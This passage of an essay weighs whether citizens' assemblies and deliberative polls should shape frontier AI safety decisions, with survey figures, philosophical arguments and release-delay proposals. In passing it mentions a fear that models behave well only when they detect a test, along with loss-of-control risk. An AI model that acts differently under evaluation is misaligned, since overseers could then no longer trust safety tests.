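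Organisers can also influence the outcome by how they present a subject. For *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026), Petit and Oleart observed the Belgian panel and an earlier European Commission panel on virtual worlds. Both panels included demonstrations of the technology like those at a trade show, and both reached conclusions largely in line with existing EU policy, which favoured investment and partnerships with companies. Petit and Oleart call this *citizenwashing*, by which they mean using a panel to create the appearance of public support while giving participants little room to change anything. They also object that panels of unconnected individuals push aside trade unions, parties and campaign groups, which have the experience to challenge an official account.

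Agreement with existing policy does not prove manipulation, as Petit and Oleart acknowledge, since informed people may think the policy is right. The Belgian panel also showed some independence. When its members presented their work, the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union acknowledged in *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics* that some distance remained between citizens' concerns and the EU's AI Act. The criticism of the trade-show format is harder to answer, because people who have spent a morning trying out a technology will find it easier to discuss how to use it than whether anyone should build it.

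### How opinions changed

Taiwan's ministry published the most complete before-and-after figures. Participants met online for an afternoon in groups of about ten, read arguments for and against each policy, and questioned eight experts. Software kept time and prompted quieter people to speak. The table shows the share of participants who agreed with each statement.

| Statement | Before | After |
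|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive impact on daily life | 67.2% | 76.5% |
| AI has a negative impact on daily life | 16.1% | 34.9% |
| The government should fine platforms heavily if their misuse of AI harms the accuracy of information | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| The government should suspend AI systems that break standards for accurate information until someone has reviewed and corrected them | 90.4% | 83.5% |
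| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data | 83.1% | 55.6% |

People came to see both more good and more harm in AI. The small groups in GM Nation? had moved in much the same way. An ordinary poll that asks whether AI is good *or* bad would miss this change.

Support for most of the strict rules fell a little but stayed above 80%. The exception was disclosure of algorithms, which lost a third of its supporters in an afternoon. The ministry gave no reason for the drop, but participants may have realised that publishing an algorithm also helps people who want to evade it. Participants' first answers were a fairly good guide to their later views on suspending AI systems, but a poor guide to their later views on disclosure. Nobody could have known this from the original survey, in which both ideas had overwhelming support.

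The poll also didn't settle one of its main questions, whether to strengthen companies' self-regulation or government supervision. Afterwards, 85% agreed that platforms should bear the primary responsibility for accurate information, and 86% agreed that the government should. Most people must have agreed with both, which was possible because they were never asked to choose.

Participants' scores on a short knowledge test rose modestly, from 3.5 to 4.0. Their trust in the digital ministry, which had commissioned the event, rose nine points to 68%. The discussion may have given them good reasons to trust the ministry, or people may think better of an institution that has just asked for their opinion.

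Meta's forum on chatbots, organised with Stanford, produced smaller changes. According to Democracy Technologies, a news site on digital participation, it was the first deliberative poll that a private company had started to collect opinions relevant to its products. Participants had two sessions of about three hours, each with a small-group discussion and then questions to a panel of six experts. NBC News' *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI* reports that the share of American participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. With 393 American participants, that was a net change of about 18 people.

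Swiss members also ended with a more favourable view of AI, and the change was statistically significant. Taiwan's result was more mixed, since the share who saw harm in their daily lives rose twice as much as the share who saw benefit. An AI research centre and an AI company organised the two exercises in which people simply became more favourable. Learning about AI may make people like it more, or participants may have learned about it from people who already liked it. An assembly run by a body with no stake in AI, or one where a prominent critic gave the main talk, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

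A control group would also help. Its members answer both questionnaires without taking part in the discussion, so any change in their answers must come from something else, such as the news. The Taiwanese ministry compared participants only with their own earlier answers. Stanford's poll on Colorado's law is one of the better-designed exercises because it had control groups of 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado. But only 52 people took part in Colorado, so a 60% result there has a margin of error of about 13 points.

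Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal joined Meta in sponsoring the 2025 forum on agents, a broader group than had sponsored Meta's earlier forums. Outside organisations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing for balance. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants liked agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but became more open to these uses if the agent protected their privacy or asked for approval before acting. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing them. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

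These conditions are sensible, and they show how deliberation can turn general unease into requirements a designer can act on. But they concern a customer's relationship with a product. Someone who wants to approve a payment before it goes through has not said whether the company should train a more capable agent next year.

Software moderators allow such polls to include far more people than a room can hold. In 2004, Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a "Deliberation Day", on which the whole country would meet in small groups a few weeks before a national election. It would have required an enormous number of facilitators. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* examines whether an AI-assisted moderator can produce some of the effects of a face-to-face deliberative poll. If it can, discussion on that scale would be more realistic. If such a moderator were used for a discussion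 of AI safety, an AI system would decide when each person could speak.

### A promise without a filter

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate is the best-known test of whether a government will act on an assembly's work. President Emmanuel Macron announced it in 2019 after the "yellow vest" protests, which had begun over a fuel tax. Its 150 members, chosen by lottery, had to find ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. Macron promised to take their proposals "without filter" and put them to a referendum, submit them to Parliament or enact them directly as regulations.

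The members met over nine months and delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron accepted all but three within days, rejecting a lower motorway speed limit, a levy on large dividends and a rewrite of the constitution's preamble.

Ministries and then Parliament filtered the proposals afterwards, when turning them into law. The convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the Climate and Resilience Act of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half, which spared most routes. Members also wanted to require owners of energy-wasting homes to renovate them fully, but the act imposed much weaker duties. A referendum on adding environmental protection to the constitution never took place because the two houses of Parliament could not agree on the wording.

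The members met again in February 2021 to judge the government's response. On average, they gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how it had used their proposals and 2.5 for whether its decisions would bring France closer to the emissions target.

Macron had promised more than a president can deliver, since Parliament is free to amend a bill. Some of what the convention's members saw as betrayal was ordinary lawmaking. Even so, the convention led to a major law within 14 months, and Macron's promise was precise enough for its members to hold the government to it, unlike the vague British pledge in the GM debate. A promise to answer every proposal in writing by a fixed date would have been easier to keep and just as easy to check.

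Among the AI exercises, only Taiwan's is plausibly connected to a new law. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, has said that the assembly's ideas became law and that scam advertisements impersonating people fell by more than 94% within a year of the law taking effect. *Taiwan*, a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie, confirms that the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act came into force on 31 July 2024, four months after the deliberation, and placed new duties on advertising platforms. The bill required platforms to disclose when an advertisement used a deepfake of a person.

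The ministry's account is more cautious than Tang's. The ministry describes the bill, which the cabinet had recently proposed, as in line with public expectations. Its published results cover labelling, detection and responsibility for accurate information, but include no question about scam advertising. The deliberation may have strengthened a plan that officials already had.

The fall in scams also had other causes. *Competing in the Cognitive Domain*, from the American defence studies centre DKI APCSS, describes a wider government campaign against fraud that began in 2024. The campaign included AI tools for finding suspicious bank accounts and a new website where the public could report scam advertisements. Nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to the act, and it is even harder to tell how much was due to the afternoon of discussion among 447 people.

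The Belgian panel came too late to influence the main decision in its field, the EU's AI Act. EU negotiators had reached a political agreement on the Act in December 2023, two months before the panel's 60 members first met. Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* explains that the members wrote a vision of what was desirable rather than a list of recommendations. A government can welcome such a vision without accepting or rejecting any specific proposal. Missions Publiques, the consultancy that ran the panel, had also worked on the French convention.

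Companies have been just as noncommittal. Meta's account of the forum on agents sets out what participants wanted but names no product that Meta changed as a result. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes a plan for such forums to guide technical and policy frameworks, alongside voluntary guidelines from a consortium that includes Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. Siu helps run the Stanford lab. If the plan works, participants will influence industry practice, but the companies will choose the questions and decide which answers to use.

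In Taiwan and France, the sponsor had the power to act on the problem and had already decided to do so. The Swiss assembly had more freedom to choose its subject, but its organisers were academics who could not adopt its proposals, and no Swiss authority had promised to respond. EPFL presents the report as "a compass for policymakers and civil society alike", which leaves policymakers free to ignore it. In Britain, the measures No 10 announced on 30 November 2026 did not include the permanent assembly that the Edinburgh report had called for in June.

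## Whether the public should have a say in safety decisions

A minister who sees no need for a citizens' assembly on AI can reply that Parliament already represents the public. Whether that reply is good enough depends on why the public should have a say, and there are two main arguments. The moral argument is that frontier models put people in danger, so whoever creates the danger owes them a justification. The practical argument is that a large and varied group makes better decisions than a small group of similar people. The practical argument fails if most people are poor judges of AI, but the moral argument can still succeed.

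### The argument from imposed risk

The moral argument has four premises:

1. Developing frontier models exposes people to a serious risk that they have not agreed to.
2. Anyone who imposes such a risk must be able to justify it to the people who bear it.
3. How much risk is acceptable is partly a question of values, which technical expertise cannot settle.
4. At present, companies and a few officials settle that question.

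If these claims are true, people have a fair complaint about who decides now. That doesn't give them a right to vote on each model, because a minister or regulator can justify a decision to people who took no part in it. The argument supports public accountability more directly than it supports an assembly or a referendum.

Some critics deny that the risk is serious. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), from the Washington think tank Brookings, accepted that superintelligent AI could be dangerous but considered it a remote prospect. It advised policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent harms. It argued that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. METR's November 2026 results on coding and optimisation have since undermined that claim.

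Brookings has since published a more worried assessment. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) propose requiring a federal licence for every frontier model. The licence would cover three risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. They chose risks that could disrupt people's health or financial markets, or that would be hard to put right.

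Another objection is that the people raising the alarm profit from it. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that the most powerful AI systems might come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials". *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argued that such fears conveniently hurt Anthropic's competitors. This is a good reason to look for evidence from people with less to gain. The AI Security Institute sells no models, and its directors told Burnham that humans could lose control of AI, though they were highly uncertain. Concern about misuse depends less on forecasts, since Burnham said criminals were already using AI tools to attack British organisations.

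The lack of consent is harder to dispute, because even people who refuse to use chatbots cannot avoid depending on hospitals and banks that someone else might use a chatbot to attack.

The demand for justification is more controversial, because a strict version would forbid almost everything. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, argues that everyone has a right not to be put at risk of harm by others. Yet every driver exposes pedestrians to some risk of death. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines the objection that such a right would leave people unable to do anything. Steigleder tries to avoid this problem by also counting the rights of the people whose actions create the risk.

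Philosophers have tried to justify imposing risks on others through consent, compensation, and a threshold below which a risk does not matter. Driving partly meets all three conditions. Most people travel by road and benefit from it, insurers pay for injuries, and legislatures set speed limits. Nobody could get eight billion people to consent in advance to the risk of an AI catastrophe, and no company could afford to compensate the victims, so the remaining option is a threshold, which somebody has to set.

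Somebody also has to decide what happens when the evidence is unclear. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) proposes that developers should have to show that the risks are manageable, rather than critics having to show that they are not. It gives an unusual reason, which is that general intelligence may not benefit a species in the long run. People can accept the rule without accepting that reason, and drug companies already have to meet a similar requirement before they can sell a medicine.

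The moral argument also has a legal version. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases a duty to regulate AI on the right to life in international human rights treaties. The ban on taking life applies directly only to agents of the state, so governments would have to protect people from private developers by regulating them. The paper also notes that the bodies monitoring these treaties see AI as a way to improve health. The right to life therefore gives a government reasons to allow development as well as to restrict it.

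### Who decides how much risk is too much

*What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, by the American non-profit Fathom, argues that which risks to accept is a question of values, and that companies choose for everyone else if they regulate themselves. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* similarly leaves experts to explain what is possible and public deliberation to establish what is desirable.

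Facts and values are hard to separate in decisions about risk. A specialist who calls a risk "low" has already judged how much risk matters, and members of the public may object to a technology because they have the facts wrong. Christiansen and Hallsson (2017), in *Democratic Decision Making and the Psychology of Risk*, consider cases where much of the public wants to restrict something that scientific experts believe to be safe. A government that gives way in such a case may be acting on a factual mistake rather than on anyone's values. Frontier AI does not fit this pattern well, because the specialists disagree and some of the most alarmed people build the models.

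The argument for giving the public a say requires only that safety decisions depend partly on values. Two specialists can agree that releasing a model carries a 1-in-10,000 risk of disaster and still disagree about whether to release it, and no further experiment would settle their disagreement. Economists might try to settle it by estimating what people pay to avoid danger, but their figures mostly come from small, familiar risks such as road accidents, which kill a few people at a time.

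The claim that companies and a few officials now make the decisions about AI safety is roughly right for the United States. Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026) describes a handful of people making decisions about AI while answering mainly to themselves and their shareholders. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, and Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, wrote the paper. Brookings receives money from Google, Amazon and Meta, so the criticism is at least awkward for some of its donors.

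Officials intervened in the summer of 2026, though not very openly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the Trump administration publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves American medicines, but twice improvised regulation because of fears about cyberattacks, first for Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to Beier and MacCarthy, the administration used its power over exports as a "kill switch" in the Anthropic case. They call the overall arrangement secretive, ad hoc licensing.

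The White House Accord that followed was public but left a lot to the companies. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets them define the scope of their own oversight. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, went further in an interview that October, calling self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure". She wanted Congress to act (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

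A defender of the present system could point out that voters elected the president and the state legislators who have passed AI laws. Illinois, for example, requires yearly outside audits of large AI models. That is fair, but an audit mainly checks whether a company has met a standard, and someone still has to decide how strict the standard should be. Byrne's committee found that Britain had not decided this either.

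Companies may have less choice about safety than their critics suppose. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models because, it said, being bound alone made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) uses this episode to argue that competition is preventing safety, since a careful company may lose the investors who would fund its next model. If Thomas is right, the level of risk results partly from competition, and nobody has chosen it. That strengthens the case for choosing it openly, whether or not the public makes the choice.

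### Whether larger groups judge better

Landemore made the best-known practical argument in *Democratic Reason* (2013), that democracy tends to produce better decisions because it brings more ways of thinking to a problem. She based part of her case on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page. In their model, members of a group take turns improving a solution until nobody can improve it further. The most able people often think alike and get stuck at the same point. In a varied group, someone is more likely to see the next step, even if each member is less able.

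The result requires every member to have some relevant ability and the group to recognise a better answer when someone offers it. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem was mathematically trivial and did not support the social conclusions people drew from it.

Recognising a better answer is especially hard in AI safety if models behave well only when they detect a test, as the OpenAI researcher feared. A varied group is more useful for spotting harms that specialists have not thought of. The Denver residents in Arnstein's example knew why people used shopkeepers who overcharged them, and the planners did not. A hospital nurse might similarly know which of an AI system's warnings staff would learn to ignore.

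*How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (Landemore, August 2026) argues that public input could make an AI model better as well as more legitimate. Its evidence is Anthropic's 2023 experiment with a public constitution, which produced a less biased chatbot. But that experiment shows only that the public can help write rules about bias. The result may not extend to rules for preventing an AI catastrophe, because nobody has experienced one, while most people have experienced unfair treatment.

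She proposed starting with a worldwide consultation through the companies' own chatbots, but saw a risk that summaries written by the models could remove the variety of opinion her argument depends on. An investigation by *The Economist* had compared 25 frontier models with a survey of values in 88 countries. It found that the models' answers were often more extreme than the average respondent's and tended to flatten moral differences.

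#### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet gave another reason to trust large groups. His *jury theorem* applies when people choose between two options by majority vote, one option is correct, and each person votes independently with the same chance of being right.

Suppose three people are each right 55% of the time. The majority is right if all three are, or if exactly two are:

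0.55³ + (3 × 0.55² × 0.45) ≈ 0.57

So the group does slightly better than any of its members. The advantage grows with the size of the group, but if each person is more often wrong than right, a larger group does worse.

| Number of voters | Chance of a correct majority if each is right 55% of the time | If each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
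| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

A small difference in voters' individual ability decides whether a large vote is very reliable or very unreliable. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) describe such results as the technical core of the argument that democracy makes good decisions, but they call crowds wise only "in suitable circumstances".

Independence is the least realistic condition. People read the same news and listen to the same experts, so they make the same mistakes. A briefing might have a one-in-five chance of misleading everyone, which would leave each voter right 45% of the time instead of 55%. A group of 101 would then reach the right answer about 70% of the time, and a group of a million only about 80%, because a group's size doesn't protect it against a bad briefing.

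Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) replaced Condorcet's conditions with more realistic ones and proved a weaker theorem, in which large crowds make mistakes but still do better than small groups. Their version also makes deliberation and education important, which Condorcet's does not. However, their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems* argues that voters' competence and independence are in tension. A citizens' assembly has this problem because its members learn by hearing the same speakers and persuading one another.

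Whether AI safety is more like the 55% case or the 45% case depends on the question:

- *Could this model help someone make a biological weapon?* Most people have no relevant knowledge, and a vivid news story could push many of them the same way. The 45% case is a real possibility, and nobody can rule it out without knowing the correct answers in advance.
- *Is a company likely to be lenient when it checks its own product?* People know a good deal about conflicts of interest from ordinary life. The 55% case is more plausible here.
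- *How much risk is worth taking for faster medical research?* The theorem does not apply unless there is a correct answer that does not depend on what people value.

Specialists' judgements are not independent of one another either. The 2025 Brookings article cites a survey of 475 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. They had read much the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views independently. The practical argument therefore supports having outsiders question experts and judge institutions, but it gives little support to a popular vote on how dangerous a model is.

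### A right to competent decisions

Jason Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, turns the moral argument against the public. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he compares voters to a jury. A defendant could rightly object to being convicted by jurors who ignored the evidence or didn't understand it. Brennan argues that voters also hold power over other people, who therefore have a right to competent decisions. By this reasoning, an ignorant electorate imposes risks on everyone without their consent, much as a reckless company does.

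Brennan thinks voters are uninformed because they have little reason to study the issues, not because they are stupid. One vote among millions almost never changes a result. He also doubts that discussion would fix this, because people often use it to defend their own side.

For frontier models, this is a serious objection to a referendum on a particular release, but a weaker one to a citizens' assembly, because a member who is one of 40 has much more influence than a voter and gets several days to learn. One alternative to ordinary elections that Brennan discusses is a lottery whose winners study the issues before they vote. But study does not guarantee competence. Participants in Taiwan's deliberative poll improved only modestly on a knowledge test.

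The demand for competence also applies to the people who make these decisions now. A company's engineers may understand a model better than anyone, but that does not make them impartial judges of whether the company should profit from it. Knowledge of machine learning also does not qualify them to decide how much danger other people should accept. Brennan's argument is strongest where a decision has a technical answer, and much weaker where informed people would still disagree about values.

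### The case for an expert agency

Many people who reject self-regulation want a permanent agency that answers to an elected legislature. Wheeler and Baer point out that America built expert institutions to oversee technologies from railways to atomic power. Such an agency can keep specialist staff and demand confidential evidence. It also remains responsible for its decisions, whereas a citizens' assembly disbands.

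Third Way, an American think tank, argues for compulsory checks before release, either by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation or by licensed private auditors. Beier and MacCarthy want independent auditors to apply standards from a neutral technical body, with advice from industry, academics and civil society groups. Under their plan, Congress would set the policy, and the public would have a say through its representatives and organisations that follow the subject.

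Under that plan, a model would count as approved if the government did not respond to an audit by a fixed deadline. This protects developers from endless delay, but it also means that a model could be released because officials were unsure or short of staff. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* supports the opposite default. Legislators should choose between the two, rather than auditors, because it is a political judgment about whether delaying a safe model is worse than releasing a dangerous one.

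An agency may also depend too much on a president. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) opposes a regulator under White House control and prefers independent standards and audits that would build on companies' existing safety systems. Thomas would let the industry write binding rules under government oversight, as happens in American finance. That would protect careful companies from less careful rivals, but it would also let companies make the first proposal for how much risk everyone else should bear.

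Supporters of assemblies do not necessarily oppose agencies. Writing with Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang, Landemore (2023) accepted that specialised government agencies might be part of the solution but objected to leaving everything to them. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* in October 2026, she discussed why elected officials, technical experts and companies should not be the only people to decide AI's purpose and limits (Landemore, 2026). Someone has to tell an agency how much risk to allow. If the legislature does so clearly, it has largely met the demand for justification. If the law only requires the agency to prevent "unreasonable" risk, officials will have to make that value judgment themselves.

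### Why everyone else should accept an assembly's verdict

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, supports public deliberation but opposes giving assemblies the power to decide. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that this would require everyone else to defer blindly to a few people. Deliberation is meant to inform the members and change their minds, so even if they resemble the population when they arrive, they may no longer share its views by the end.

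Taiwan's poll shows the problem. Participants' support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell sharply, but most of the public probably still favored the idea. If the government had dropped it because of the poll, it would have acted against the wishes of people who had not heard the arguments and could not vote the participants out.

One reply is that citizens already defer to MPs and regulators. But voters can remove an MP, and MPs can remove a minister, while nobody can remove an assembly member once the assembly has ended. Lafont thinks assemblies are better used to challenge official decisions and start wider debate. If an assembly published its reasons, other people could examine them and decide for themselves whether they agree.

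The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University has published a related criticism, that research on AI and democracy should pay less attention to temporary assemblies and more to lasting democratic publics and how they shape what people do together. A trade union or a patients' group can keep pressing a minister for years after an assembly ends.

Landemore's plan partly answers these objections by adding national assemblies and, where possible, referendums after the first online consultation. She admits that a document based on chatbot users would have limited legitimacy, but notes that most early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected them. This history shows that an unfair start can lead to something better, but it gives the people left out no reason to accept the result in the meantime. A later generation may also be unable to correct a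 bad decision about a frontier model.

### One decision about one model

In August 2026, Xiyue proposed that assemblies decide questions of value and leave technical incidents to specialists, which is consistent with much of this criticism. A hypothetical case illustrates how well this would work.

Suppose a developer has finished a model that would speed up medical research. Specialists expect it to bring new treatments forward by a year and so save 200,000 lives. They also think that releasing it would slightly raise the chance of a catastrophe that kills 100 million people. If all that matters is the expected number of deaths, the developer should release the model as long as the added chance is below:

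200,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.002, or 1 in 500

People can reasonably reject that rule. Someone with an incurable disease has much more to gain than a healthy person, who mostly bears the risk. Some people also think it is worse for 100 million people to die at once than for the same number to die separately, because a society may never recover.

Whether a risk is acceptable can depend on whether it is measured by the danger to each person or by the number of people who could die at once. Suppose that releasing an AI model carried a 1-in-500 chance of killing 100 million of the world's eight billion people within a year. Each person's risk of death would be 1 in 40,000, which is below the yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 that Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets for the risk an industrial activity may impose on a member of the public. But the same guidance treats an accident that kills 50 people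 as intolerable if its yearly chance is above 1 in 5,000, and the release would be ten times as likely as that to kill 100 million. A citizens' assembly could usefully discuss which standard to follow, and its members would not need to know how the model works.

Members would have to give an answer specific enough for an official to use, such as "accept no more than a 1-in-50,000 chance of a disaster on this scale" rather than "put safety first." Facilitators could help them reach one by asking about a series of imaginary releases, each with different risks and benefits.

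The assembly would also have to say what to do when specialists disagree. Suppose one group puts the added risk at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 100. The ordinary average is about 1 in 200, which is too high under the expected-deaths rule. The geometric mean, which is also commonly used to combine such estimates, is 1 in 1,000, which is low enough. The choice of average looks purely technical, but it would determine whether the model was released. Xiyue's proposal does not address this, though members could settle it in advance by saying how cautious officials should be.

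A yes-or-no question would leave out better options. Three more months of testing would cause about 50,000 deaths by delaying treatments. Under the expected-deaths rule, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 2,000. The developer could also restrict the model to approved medical researchers. This would keep much of the benefit and reduce misuse, but it would do less to prevent loss of control.

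Xiyue does not specify who should make the final decision. Somebody must take responsibility for it, and the best candidate is a minister or an agency answerable to the legislature. They could publish the estimates, the assembly's limit and the reasons for any departure from it. This arrangement would answer most of Lafont's objection, because the assembly would advise and elected representatives would still be in charge.

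In an emergency, the assembly might let officials suspend the model for up to two weeks on suspicion alone, but require a vote in Parliament for a longer suspension. Hospitals might depend on the model by then, so the assembly would also need to decide which uses could continue. Officials couldn't suspend an open-weight model once it was released, so the assembly would have to consider that case beforehand.

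After a release, reviewers would learn more by checking whether the developer had disclosed all its test results and whether officials had kept to the agreed limits than by looking only at the outcome. Even if the true risk was 1 in 100, a release would end well 99 times out of 100. The worst outcomes might leave nobody to hold a review, so the work before release is the most important part of the proposal.

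## Whether public discussion can be quick, informed and independent

The limits an assembly sets for a frontier model are useful only if they are ready before the developer releases it, and the models may be improving too fast for that. Companies and governments also keep some of the evidence secret, and the people who know most about the risks often have a financial stake in what the public decides.

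### Nine months of progress

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared AI to the hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings* and politics to Treebeard, a wise, tree-like creature. Treebeard needs a full day to greet another tree, so the hobbits can hardly get him to defend his own forest in time.

The French climate convention met over nine months. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, as METR reported in November 2026, then over *t* months they grow by a factor of:

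2^(*t* ÷ 3.6)

Nine months is two and a half doublings, so the factor is about 5.7. The table shows what the same formula gives for other periods, starting from the 27-hour horizon that public models had reached by then.

| Period | Growth in time horizons | What 27 hours would become |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, the wait Anthropic has adopted | 1.1 times | 30 hours |
| 60 days, the shorter wait in Amodei's plan | 1.5 times | 39 hours |
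| 90 days, the longer wait | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| 9 months, an assembly on the French model | 5.7 times | 153 hours |
| 23 months, the assembly and the law that followed | 84 times | about 2,300 hours |

So if the trend held, an assembly that opened when models could do about three days' skilled work would close when they could do about four weeks' worth. But the last row of the table matters more, because after the French citizens had finished, the government and Parliament took another 14 months to pass a law. Leaving the citizens out would have saved less than half the time.

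American politicians have been slow to act even without consulting the public. VandeHei and Allen (2026) pointed out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's September call for a slowdown. Slowness is therefore a problem for any democratic way of making rules, and a reason to start early.

It is also a reason to choose the question carefully, because questions about what a model can do usually go out of date faster than questions about who should decide, and on what grounds. Suppose an assembly had met in March 2025, when the time horizon was about an hour, and recommended special checks for any model that passed two hours. Leading models would probably have passed that mark within the year, and officials would have had to check all of them or ignore the rule.

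| Likely to be out of date in nine months | Likely to last |
|---|---|
| Should the government restrict this year's most powerful model? | What should a developer have to prove before releasing a more powerful model than any before it? |
| Can AI agents break into a hospital's computers? | Who may suspend a model if officials suspect that it can? |
| Is three months of testing enough? | What evidence should end a waiting period? |

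The Health and Safety Executive's limit on the yearly risk to a member of the public is in guidance from 2001, though British industry has changed a great deal since. An answer about AI might not last as long. People might accept more risk once a model had cured a disease they feared, or less after a serious accident. Evidence can also arrive after a discussion ends. GM Nation?, for example, closed three months before the first results of the farm trials came out. An assembly could deal with both problems by meeting again on a fixed date or after a specified event, such as a model passing a test for dangerous capabilities.

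### What a 60-day wait is for

Amodei's November plan would legally require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would create some time for public discussion. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the wait as a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the passage that explains the wait. Amodei regards self-improvement as a spectrum, from models writing code for filtering data, as they have done for years, to models building their successors with no human involvement, which none can do yet. The wait is meant to draw a line between the two.

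A nine-month assembly would last three to four and a half times as long as this wait, so the wait is too short for the public to deliberate from scratch about a new model. Evaluators could, however, use it to apply limits that an assembly had already set. Amodei would also let a "qualified agency" lengthen the wait substantially, and citizens could say beforehand what should justify an extension, such as a failed test or a developer's refusal to hand over data.

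Anthropic has not adopted the wait it recommends. Instead, for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who thinks the companies should stop altogether, calculated that if the point of no return is six model generations away, these waits would delay it by 84 days. By the same arithmetic, waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months, enough for an assembly and part of the lawmaking. Both estimates are generous because they assume that nothing else advances during the waits, when people and older models would carry on working.

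Amodei replies that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, and that even a short wait prevents a new model from starting on its successor at once, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. In the meantime, it moved staff to security work, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. This suggests that a delay of weeks can be useful to engineers, though nobody outside the company can easily tell how serious the problems were.

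### Judging without the details

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to the companies' joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and are not an immediate threat to the public. The statement does not name any algorithm, and the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

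Millions of people who bank and send messages online therefore face a risk that they cannot examine. The companies have a good reason to withhold the details, since a description of the flaw could help a criminal exploit it. Few people could follow the mathematics anyway, but the public might still want to know how worried to be, and the official announcements made that hard to judge. On 2 December, three American federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), reported no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA alone issued a second notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) recounts that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both may be true, since a threat can be significant without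 being immediate.

Well-informed outsiders had been guessing about what the companies had found. On 28 November, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) discussed speculation that the companies were withholding results too dangerous to publish, and gave a reason to suspect that they weren't. A week later, the companies announced that they had restricted access to this kind of result. But the general danger was never secret. In September, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) had argued that widely used encryption depends on unproven mathematical assumptions and that AI might break it. People could have discussed what a company should do in that event without knowing that it was imminent.

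Anthropic was more open about another discovery. On 30 November it disclosed that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind newer encryption standards meant to withstand future quantum computers. VandeHei and Allen report that outside experts noted the attack needed an impractical amount of computing power. Cryptographers were still alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. Independent specialists could examine the attack and explain how serious it was, so the public did not have to understand it.

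The companies' joint statement cites Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She argues that attempts to break cryptography make it stronger. EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026) reports that she wants organisations to prepare faster for the new standards but does not think the recent findings show that current encryption is failing.

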